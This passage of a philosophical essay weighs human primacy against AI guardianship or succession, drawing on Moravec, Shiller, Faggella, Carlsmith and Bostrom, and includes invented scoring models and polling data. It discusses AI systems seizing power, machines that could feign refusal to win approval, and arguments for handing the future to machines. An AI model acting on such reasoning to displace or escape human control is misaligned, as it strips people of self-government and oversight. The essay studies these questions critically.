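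When Williams asks which side we are on, Singer replies, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but he says that if one did, we should accept the verdict. Williams had doubted that an impartial observer could guide us, because someone who really felt all the world's suffering would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that such an observer would count happiness as well. Grau replies that pleasures would be little consolation to anyone in so much torment. That may be true, but a judge can know that suffering is bad without feeling it.

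Savulescu allows people to resist the aliens out of self-interest, as a soldier with a duty to die for his country might have most reason to desert. Grau points out that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether people who reject species loyalty could justify resistance morally. They can, because most moral theories other than utilitarianism forbid killing innocent people to make the world better, whoever the victims are. If wise humans decided to kill a quarrelsome alien species painlessly, the aliens would be entitled to resist, and we can say so without any loyalty to them. This argument doesn't support human primacy, though, because machines that only took over steering the future would not have killed anyone.

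Savulescu has since explored a modest loyalty to humanity. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change Williams's fire example so that the humans in the building are permanently unconscious, and doubt that we would then do everything we could to rescue them. Given a choice between one such human and a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person, they would save the alien. But if the human is a person too, they find it plausible that we may save the human instead, because humans share a history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. They consider this a very weak reason, and they admit that even their modest view may turn out to be an irrational bias.

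Even a weak reason can break a tie like the one between the human-led and machine-led histories. But partiality can favour the human-led history only if steering the future is itself a good that one should want for one's own side. A rescuer's partiality benefits the person rescued by saving her life, whereas the two histories benefit people equally. Partiality does not show that steering is itself such a good.

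### Human values and existing value

Agar fears that superior beings might be entitled to sacrifice us, but he also has another reason for wanting humans to stay much as they are. He holds a view he calls species relativism, that experiences and ways of living which one species properly values may have no value for another. A mind that never forgot anything, for example, might see no point in a family photograph album. Blackford (2021) examines this view in *Destiny and Desire*. Agar applies it to enhanced humans, but if he is right, machines guided by their own values might also fill the galaxy with things that only machines have reason to want.

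However, whether the human-led and machine-led histories are equally good depends on whose standards are used. If they are equal by human standards, the machines have provided everything people value, unless people value steering itself, which is the point in dispute. If they are equal only by machine standards, people should prefer the human-led history because it contains more of what they value. Species relativism therefore supports human primacy mainly as a means to what people value.

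Blackford doubts that all humans share a rich set of values. Societies agree on a few things, such as their own survival and love for children, but they differ beyond that, and some of their disagreements look permanent. He also thinks it may be natural for people to chafe at their limits, and suggests that evolution may have produced a species whose nature is to try to change itself. People like that might care more about what comes after them than about staying in charge.

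The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid, which perhaps we should not demolish even to build a finer one in its place. Cohen thought we should preserve human beings partly because they are valuable and partly because "they are us". One could extend this argument to the long human practice of running our own affairs, with all its quarrels and mistakes. But if a kind machine had secretly steered history since the Stone Age, the same reasoning would favour leaving the machine in charge, because it favours keeping whoever already has control.

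### Mind children and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to the end of human primacy. In *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, he predicts a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The book's title suggests that he did not mind because he saw the machines as humanity's children. Parents hope that their children will outdo them, and few feel wronged when their children inherit from them. Moravec imagined the machines spreading outward from the sun and "converting nonlife into mind".

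But children inherit because their parents die anyway, whereas humanity need not die at any particular time. A son who takes his parents' house and savings while they are still using them is stealing. Parents also know roughly what a good life for their child would be like, and The New Atlantis doubts that we can know this about machines. Our lemur-like ancestors could hardly have imagined a good human life, and we probably have more in common with them than we would with such machines. This is a reason to doubt that succession would be good, but it doesn't prove that it would be bad, since human lives may well be better than lemurs' even though no lemur could have known it.

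The American philosopher Derek Shiller turned the hope for successors into an argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can make the world much better for future generations at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. People will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose.
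3. Such beings could have much better lives than humans, so the world would be much better if they had the resources that humans would otherwise use.
4. Making way for them would cost living people fairly little.

Shiller concludes that people should bring about their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to these beings.

Shiller's premise about future generations resembles common sense about climate change, but people who cut carbon emissions are usually trying to help whoever comes next, whereas the successors he describes will exist only if people decide to make them. If they never exist, it is hard to see who would be wronged. His premise about choosing traits assumes that designers could make a machine happy on purpose. If they were wrong, billions of people would be replaced by machines that feel nothing.

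Even if artificial beings would have wonderful lives, human extinction would add very little to total wellbeing. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light, so successors who spread through the solar system could leave the planet to humans and give up almost nothing. Extinction would also do substantial harm to living people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do matters to them partly because they expect others to live after them. If everyone became infertile, he thought, many people would lose interest in projects such as cancer research. People might find this less depressing if successors continued some of those projects, but those who wanted grandchildren still wouldn't have any.

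Ted Chu argues in his 2014 book that humans should advance cosmic evolution by creating self-improving "cosmic beings". He does not base this case on the successors' happiness, and he thinks human happiness and peace are great goals only if they serve cosmic evolution. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt this purpose if it serves none of the values people already have, and finds no convincing answer in the book.

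Daniel Faggella, an American writer on AI, is more selective about successors. He wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it determine the future of life rather than humanity. Among other things, it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and forms of value. He therefore has reason to oppose an AI race that would produce a powerful machine without these qualities.

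The "you" in Faggella's definition raises a problem about consent. If he would gladly hand over the future but his neighbour would not, his approval does not give the machine a right to govern his neighbour. Living people also have claims that do not depend on how valuable those people are. A tenant may keep her flat until the lease runs out, even if a more deserving tenant turns up, and humanity has a stronger claim to go on living on Earth than she has to her flat.

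People might also be unable to recognise a worthy successor. They could test a machine's abilities, but the best evidence of its moral value would be how it behaved once it no longer needed their approval, and by then they could not take back control. A machine that refused to replace people who objected would seem worthier than one that agreed to, so the best candidates might be the least willing to succeed us. Even a refusal would not be conclusive, because it could be insincere, as Julius Caesar's public refusal of a crown may have been.

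### Carlsmith on sharing power

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, thinks people should neither control everything nor hand everything over. In his series of essays *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), he takes seriously the danger that AI systems will seize power. He gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who spent his summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and treated them very gently until one killed him. But Carlsmith also distrusts the wish to control everything, which such dangers can encourage.

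Some writers on AI risk argue that even a small difference in values could be disastrous if a very powerful agent pursued its values without limit. Carlsmith points out that humans' values differ from each other's too. If the argument is right, each person may have to fear a future steered by other humans and want to do all the steering herself, which few people would accept. Someone who fears machines for this reason has to explain why differences between humans are so much safer, or admit that other people's values are also a threat.

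Carlsmith recommends treating minds with different values partly the way liberal societies treat citizens who disagree, with tolerance, respect for boundaries and willingness to compromise. The divided history, in which humans keep the Earth, is one possible compromise. If the machines have interests, they may have a right to a share of power. If they have no interests, sharing power with them is at most a precaution. In either case, people would need a secure say over their own lives and societies, but not the main say over everything.

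This makes Carlsmith's position easier to defend than human primacy, though it might be harder to maintain. Machines that became a thousand times more powerful could break the agreement whenever they liked. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith also considered whether free competition might eventually favour agents that care about little except gaining power. Preventing that might require an authority strong enough to be dangerous itself.

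### Enhanced humans and copied minds

People might try to keep their primacy by becoming more capable themselves. Erler and Müller report Elon Musk's argument that AI threatens to make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Erler and Müller also distinguish enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from a tool such as a calculator, which does a sum for her without making her better at arithmetic. By this distinction, a woman with a superintelligent adviser in her pocket is no more capable than before. Implanting the adviser in her brain might not help much either, if it still did nearly all the thinking.

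Enhanced people would also have to count as human. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and he thinks radical enhancement would probably create barriers to breeding. Blackford doubts this, because people who had stopped ageing could still have babies with people who hadn't.

A copied mind would fail Agar's test. Moravec thought that a person is the pattern of activity in her head and body and that "the rest is jelly", so she would survive as a machine if the pattern did. The New Atlantis objects that a machine with perfect memory and much faster thoughts would have such different abilities and interests that it might be related to her only as an adult is to the baby he once was. A copy that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would gain a thousand years of experience in one year. It might begin with all her loyalties to other people and have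 few of them left by the end of that year.

| Test of being human | Enhanced person | Copied mind | Newly designed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can breed with other humans (Agar) | Probably | No | No |
| Fits the everyday idea of a human being (Grau) | Probably | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Shares the history in which humans became persons (Pugh and colleagues) | Yes | Arguably | Only through human writing |

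Passing these tests would not guarantee what most people want from human primacy. Ten thousand enhanced people who governed everyone else would still be human on Agar's test if they could have children with their subjects. If everyone could have the same enhancement, an ordinary woman could join the rulers, but she might lose her say in how she is governed if she chose to remain unenhanced.

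## Weighing futures in which humans are not the most capable agents

A woman might lose her say in how she is governed but gain three hundred years of good health. Whether that would be a good trade depends on how much self-determination matters compared with everything else people value. Self-determination here means both running one's own life and helping to govern common affairs. People who agree that it matters can still weigh it so differently that they choose opposite futures.

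### Three futures with invented scores

Suppose humanity must choose among three futures. Under restraint, people never build a superintelligence and go on governing themselves about as well as they do now. Under benevolent guardianship, a kind superintelligence cures most diseases, prevents wars and makes the important decisions, and some conscious machines also live well. Under succession, humans die out and leave everything to machines with wonderful lives, as Shiller proposed. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100.

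| Future | Human welfare | Human self-determination | Other minds' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| Benevolent guardianship | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| Succession | 0 | 0 | 100 |

### Four ways to count self-determination

The simplest way to weigh these futures is to treat self-determination as one good among others, multiply the points for each good by its weight, and add the results. Moving from restraint to guardianship gains 40 points of human welfare and loses 50 points of self-determination. If human welfare has a weight of 1 and other minds have a weight of 0, guardianship scores higher only when self-determination has a weight below 40/50, or 0.8. Sparrow seems to weigh goods this way, since he allows that other goods could in principle outweigh freedom.

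Giving weight to machine welfare makes guardianship easier to accept. If other minds have a weight of 0.5, guardianship gains another 20 points, and the limit rises to 60/50, or 1.2. Succession requires a much higher weight. With self-determination at 0.8, it beats guardianship only if other minds have a weight above 1.9, which means counting a point of machine welfare nearly twice as much as a point of human welfare. That result depends on a scale that stops at 100, and a utilitarian would want a much longer scale if there were a thousand times as many machines as people.

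People often trade some autonomy for other benefits, for instance when they take a better-paid job with a stricter boss. But giving autonomy a fixed weight means counting every loss of it equally, and losing the last of it may matter most. Someone who lets a machine plan the railways gives up much less than someone who gives up the power to dismiss the machine.

Self-determination might instead be a condition on the value of everything else, so that people's happiness counts only to the extent that they direct their own lives. We can represent this by dividing self-determination by 100 and multiplying the result by welfare. Restraint then scores 50 × 0.8 = 40, higher than guardianship at 90 × 0.3 = 27. Anyone troubled by Kateb's case of drugged and contented people may find this view attractive.

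Multiplying welfare by how much say people have gives implausible results when welfare is negative. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by two researchers at the research organisation Forethought, also treats the value of the future as a product of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that these factors run only from zero to one, although people could easily produce futures with negative value. The same objection applies here. If human welfare were minus 50 in both futures, restraint would score minus 40 and guardianship minus 15, as if misery mattered less when people had no say in it. A defender could apply the multiplier only to happiness and count suffering in full. That seems right anyway, because a toothache hurts a prisoner as much as anyone else.

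Once machines count, the condition can also rank replacing humans highest, even though it is meant to protect human self-determination. If we add other minds at a weight of 0.5, restraint scores 40, guardianship 27 + 20 = 47, and succession 50. Succession comes out ahead because the condition discounts most of the happiness humans would have under guardianship.

Someone who gives self-determination absolute priority ranks the futures by it and uses welfare only to break ties. Restraint wins by 80 to 30, and would still win however high guardianship scored for welfare. Rawls gave the basic liberties roughly this kind of priority over economic gains, though only in societies with reasonably favourable conditions. Without some such limit the view is hard to believe, because it implies that a future scoring 31 for self-determination and 1 for welfare is better than one scoring 30 and 90.

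Priority up to a minimum is more plausible. If the minimum is 25, both restraint and guardianship meet it, and guardianship is better because it provides more welfare. If the minimum is 40, only restraint meets it. A republican would probably set the minimum at the point where people could still remove the machine.

Finally, self-determination might be a right that nobody may trade away on other people's behalf. A right limits what people may do to one another, regardless of how this affects the total amount of self-determination. A company that launched a guardian machine without asking anyone would then wrong people even if they were all grateful afterwards. If everybody freely agreed to guardianship, they would have waived the right, but giving self-determination absolute priority would still favour restraint.

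This view explains why consent matters, but it leaves unclear how much consent is needed and how much risk is acceptable. If each person's right gave her a veto, one objector could deprive eight billion people of a cure for cancer. Letting a majority override her would require some limit on what majorities may do. We do not usually think careful drivers violate pedestrians' rights by exposing them to some risk, but there is no agreed figure for how much risk of losing control a company may impose on other people.

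### Being unsure which theory is right

Suppose a person is unsure how much weight self-determination deserves. She has 60 per cent credence in a weight of 0.5 and 40 per cent in a weight of 1.5, and she leaves other minds out of the calculation.

| Future | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 1.5 | Average, using her credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 90 | 170 | 122 |
| Benevolent guardianship | 105 | 135 | 117 |

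Restraint is the better choice overall, even though the theory she finds more probable favours guardianship. Under that theory, which uses a weight of 0.5, the wrong choice loses 15 points. Under the less probable theory, which uses a weight of 1.5, it loses 35, so that theory has more influence on the result.

But these numbers assume that a point of welfare is worth the same on both theories. We could equally assume that self-determination is worth the same on both, with a weight of 1, and that welfare has a weight of 2 on one theory and two-thirds on the other. The trade-off between welfare and self-determination within each theory would not change. Yet guardianship would now win, with an average of 162 against about 153 for restraint.

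Each theory includes a way to compare welfare with self-determination, but neither includes a way to compare a loss under one theory with a loss under the other. Her answer therefore depends on the units she chooses for that comparison, just as adding a price in pounds to one in yen depends on an exchange rate.

She could give the theories equal stakes by counting the gap between restraint and guardianship as 1 on each. Guardianship then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. This treats the theories fairly in one sense, but it assumes that the stakes cannot be higher on one theory than on the other. The result also depends on which options she includes. She might add succession, which she would never choose and which scores 0 on both theories when other minds do not count. If she then sets the best option on each theory at 1 and the worst at 0, guardianship's lead shrinks to about 0.918 against 0.914.

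The problem is worse with theories on which no amount of welfare can make up for lost self-determination, because even 1 per cent credence in such a theory might determine the answer. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) writes that people clearly should take moral uncertainty into account, but that exactly how to do so is an open question.

### Disaster on the way

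The scores so far leave out the risk that people don't get the future they choose. Suppose that an attempt to build a benevolent guardian either succeeds or kills everyone, and that the second outcome scores 0 for everything. With self-determination weighted at 0.5, guardianship scores 105 and restraint 90, so the attempt is worth making only if the risk of disaster is below about 14 per cent. If self-determination has a weight of 0, the limit is about 44 per cent. At a weight of 0.8 the two futures tie, so any risk of disaster favours restraint.

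Restraint has risks too, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If those risks gave restraint a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, its value at a weight of 0.5 would fall from 90 to 81, and the acceptable risk of attempting guardianship would rise to about 23 per cent. People who agree on how dangerous the machine is can therefore still reach different conclusions about whether to build it.

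### Keeping options open

People can reverse a choice of restraint next year, but they may be unable to reverse guardianship and could not reverse extinction. This gives a person who is unsure of her values a reason to wait.

Suppose the woman with divided credences would find out within fifty years which weight was right. If she waits, she can then choose guardianship, worth 105, or restraint, worth 170, depending on what she learns. Waiting is therefore worth an average of 0.6 × 105 + 0.4 × 170 = 131, compared with 122 for permanent restraint and 117 for guardianship now. This advantage does not depend on the choice of units, because waiting lets her choose the best option under whichever theory proves right. While she waits, however, people go on dying of diseases the guardian would have cured. She also might not learn anything, because philosophers have argued about freedom and happiness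 since Plato without settling the matter.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about humanity as a whole. He writes that if we are profoundly unsure what would make the future good, there is "great option value" in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a future, they might choose one that looked perfect but was dismal. A well-disposed superintelligence would be quite like that genie.

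Option value supports human control only as a means of keeping options open, and only to the extent that humans do this better than anyone else would. Humans might start a nuclear war or let a dictator take over the world, and a guardian that they could dismiss might protect their options better than they do. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the philosopher William MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. A guardian might belong in such a state if its term of office really ended.

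### Whether kind disempowerment is a catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could end in an existential catastrophe, but whether a future in which people are treated well could count as one depends on the definition. For Bostrom, a risk is existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to permanently destroy most of its "potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in his influential book *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord allows that most people in a dystopia might want to live there, so a future could be catastrophic by his definition even if people were content with it.

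Neither definition mentions who is in charge. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines. He calls a future a "flawed realization" if humanity reaches the highest feasible level of technology but can never achieve more than a small part of the value it might have. His example is a rich civilisation of machines without conscious experience.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future that tests these definitions. People live well, as in Bales's milder outcome, but get only a tiny share of the cosmos. If conscious machines fill the rest with excellent lives, Earth-originating life has achieved a great deal, and Bostrom's definition gives no reason to call the result a catastrophe. If the machines are unconscious, nearly all possible value is lost. Yet people on Earth might live the same way in both cases, with equally little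 say over anything beyond their planet.

Greaves (2023) similarly concludes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that other intelligent, sentient beings could replace humans as the dominant species without causing a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. But she adds in a footnote that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could also count as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks self-determination has enormous final value could therefore call guardianship a catastrophe, but they would need to defend that valuation, because it is not part of Greaves's definition.

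An older test, from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), takes people's own hopes into account. It classes harm as "terminal" if the harm kills its victims or irreversibly reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence. By this test, a woman who hoped to become prime minister might suffer terminal harm under a kind guardian, while her brother, who hoped to grow roses, would not.

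Permanent disempowerment is easy to call a catastrophe if institutions that no longer need people let them go hungry. If people still live well, whether it is a catastrophe depends on which of the four ways of counting we use.

Permanence has to be a matter of degree too. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. She thinks its arrival should still count as a catastrophe, because it moves so much probability from much better futures to much worse ones. By the same reasoning, a legal right to dismiss the guardian would do little to keep options open if people had only a 1 per cent chance of enforcing it.

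Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. One of his examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. He thinks a technologically mature civilisation would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so on his view a permanent ban on superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, though a temporary one could be prudent.

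### Surviving and flourishing

A future can avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define "Surviving" as the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, and "Flourishing" as the expected value of the future if we do avoid one. The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two. If Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 40 per cent of the best feasible value, the expected value is 32 per cent of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise this to 40 per cent, whereas making the future as good as possible, without changing the odds of survival, would raise it to 80 per cent.

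*How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares humanity to an expedition trying to reach an uninhabited island. The expedition could succeed because the island is big, meaning that many different kinds of society would be close to the best. If the island is small, a society could be pleasant and still not be close to the best. Whether a society under guardianship could come close depends on what makes a future nearly the best, and a guardian that committed to one direction too early might miss such a future.

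In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers work on Flourishing roughly comparable in priority to work on Surviving, though probably harder to make progress on. This seems right if people successfully create a superintelligence, since they would by definition have avoided its hostility but would still have to decide what to do with it.

Measuring every future against the best one can make good lives sound worthless. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value would be barren or hollow. Our world without its pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible, but few of its inhabitants would feel cheated. A person could reasonably refuse to give up her government for the sake of a better galaxy, because the galaxy was never hers.

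### When to build

Delaying superintelligence keeps options open, but about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds forever and live about another 1,400 years, unless the launch killed everyone. If the risk of that is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

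Counting the loss of self-determination hardly changes this result. Bostrom lets the quality of a year differ before and after the launch. If a year under a superintelligence were half as good because people had lost control, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent. Quality of life would have to fall below 3 per cent of today's before even a perfectly safe launch came out worse in the model than not launching. The gain in years is large enough to outweigh almost any loss, but this assumes that self-determination is one good to be weighed among others, so someone who treats it as a right will reject the calculation.

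The model also doesn't account for who dies. Bostrom notes that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity killed. If a launch were certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the other 4 per cent 1,400 years each, the average would be 56 years, which is more than 40. The surgery analogy fails here because a patient consents to risk his own life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused.

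Most of the paper concerns when to launch. If safety research reduces the risk by a steady proportion each year, waiting makes a bad launch less likely, but people continue to die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The following are the best delays under Bostrom's formula, given an initial risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
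| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays in launching a superintelligence make sense when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and needn't last long if progress is fast. The best delay is usually longer for people who care less about the distant future or who place diminishing value on extra years of life. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has less reason to hurry.

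Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a machine capable enough to launch, because they can then study the actual system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But competition might prevent developers from pausing. He sees a short pause by a company with a clear lead as relatively safe, but he says nobody currently leads by more than a few months.

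He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or to the military, a short ban might become permanent, and enforcing it might require a totalitarian state. The last danger matters to anyone who wants restraint to protect self-determination. If enforcement cut restraint's score for self-determination from 80 to 40, restraint would beat guardianship only when self-determination had a weight above 4.

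In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves imply any policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he left out the effect on future generations, which would matter for an overall verdict. This omission is very large, because he argued in the 2013 paper that even a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion lives, given how many people might live later. On that view, waiting even centuries could be worthwhile if it made the launch safer.

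### What the public wants

American surveys show strong support for keeping people in charge. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI. In the poll, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute's fuller results, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30 per cent thought it should never be developed.

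Sixty-five per cent of the same respondents called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent said the same of possible human extinction. The question did not ask them to compare the two, so the similar figures do not mean they thought both equally bad. Majorities also saw good reasons to build it, including solving major scientific challenges (67 per cent) and ending disease, ageing and death (58 per cent).

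The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch appeals both to people who fear a malfunction and to people who value self-government, so we can learn little from this result about how much voters would give up for safety or self-government.

Survey questions about particular decisions are more relevant to how people would weigh a future with more capable AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whom people would rely on to read a medical scan if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Eighty-one per cent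 chose both AI and a human, 14 per cent only a human and 3 per cent only AI. Those who chose both may have been willing to give up some accuracy for human involvement, or they may have expected the two together to do better than either alone.

Americans have mixed views about being surpassed by AI. In a survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 65.9 per cent agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both.

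Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that, when asked which concerns them more, voters lean towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control. It also found that 42 per cent thought AI would be more helpful and 39 per cent more harmful. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found more pessimism when it asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next decade, with 17 per cent expecting a positive effect and 42 per cent a negative one.

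Respondents were not asked whether they would give up their vote to a machine they could trust completely in exchange for three hundred years of good health. Their answers therefore reflect both how much they value self-determination and how much they distrust AI. Even a clear answer to that question would not tell us which way of counting is correct, but it would matter a great deal if self-determination is a right, because people can waive a right only by consenting. However, Americans could not consent for Indians or Nigerians, and nobody can poll the generations not yet born who would live under a permanent guardian.
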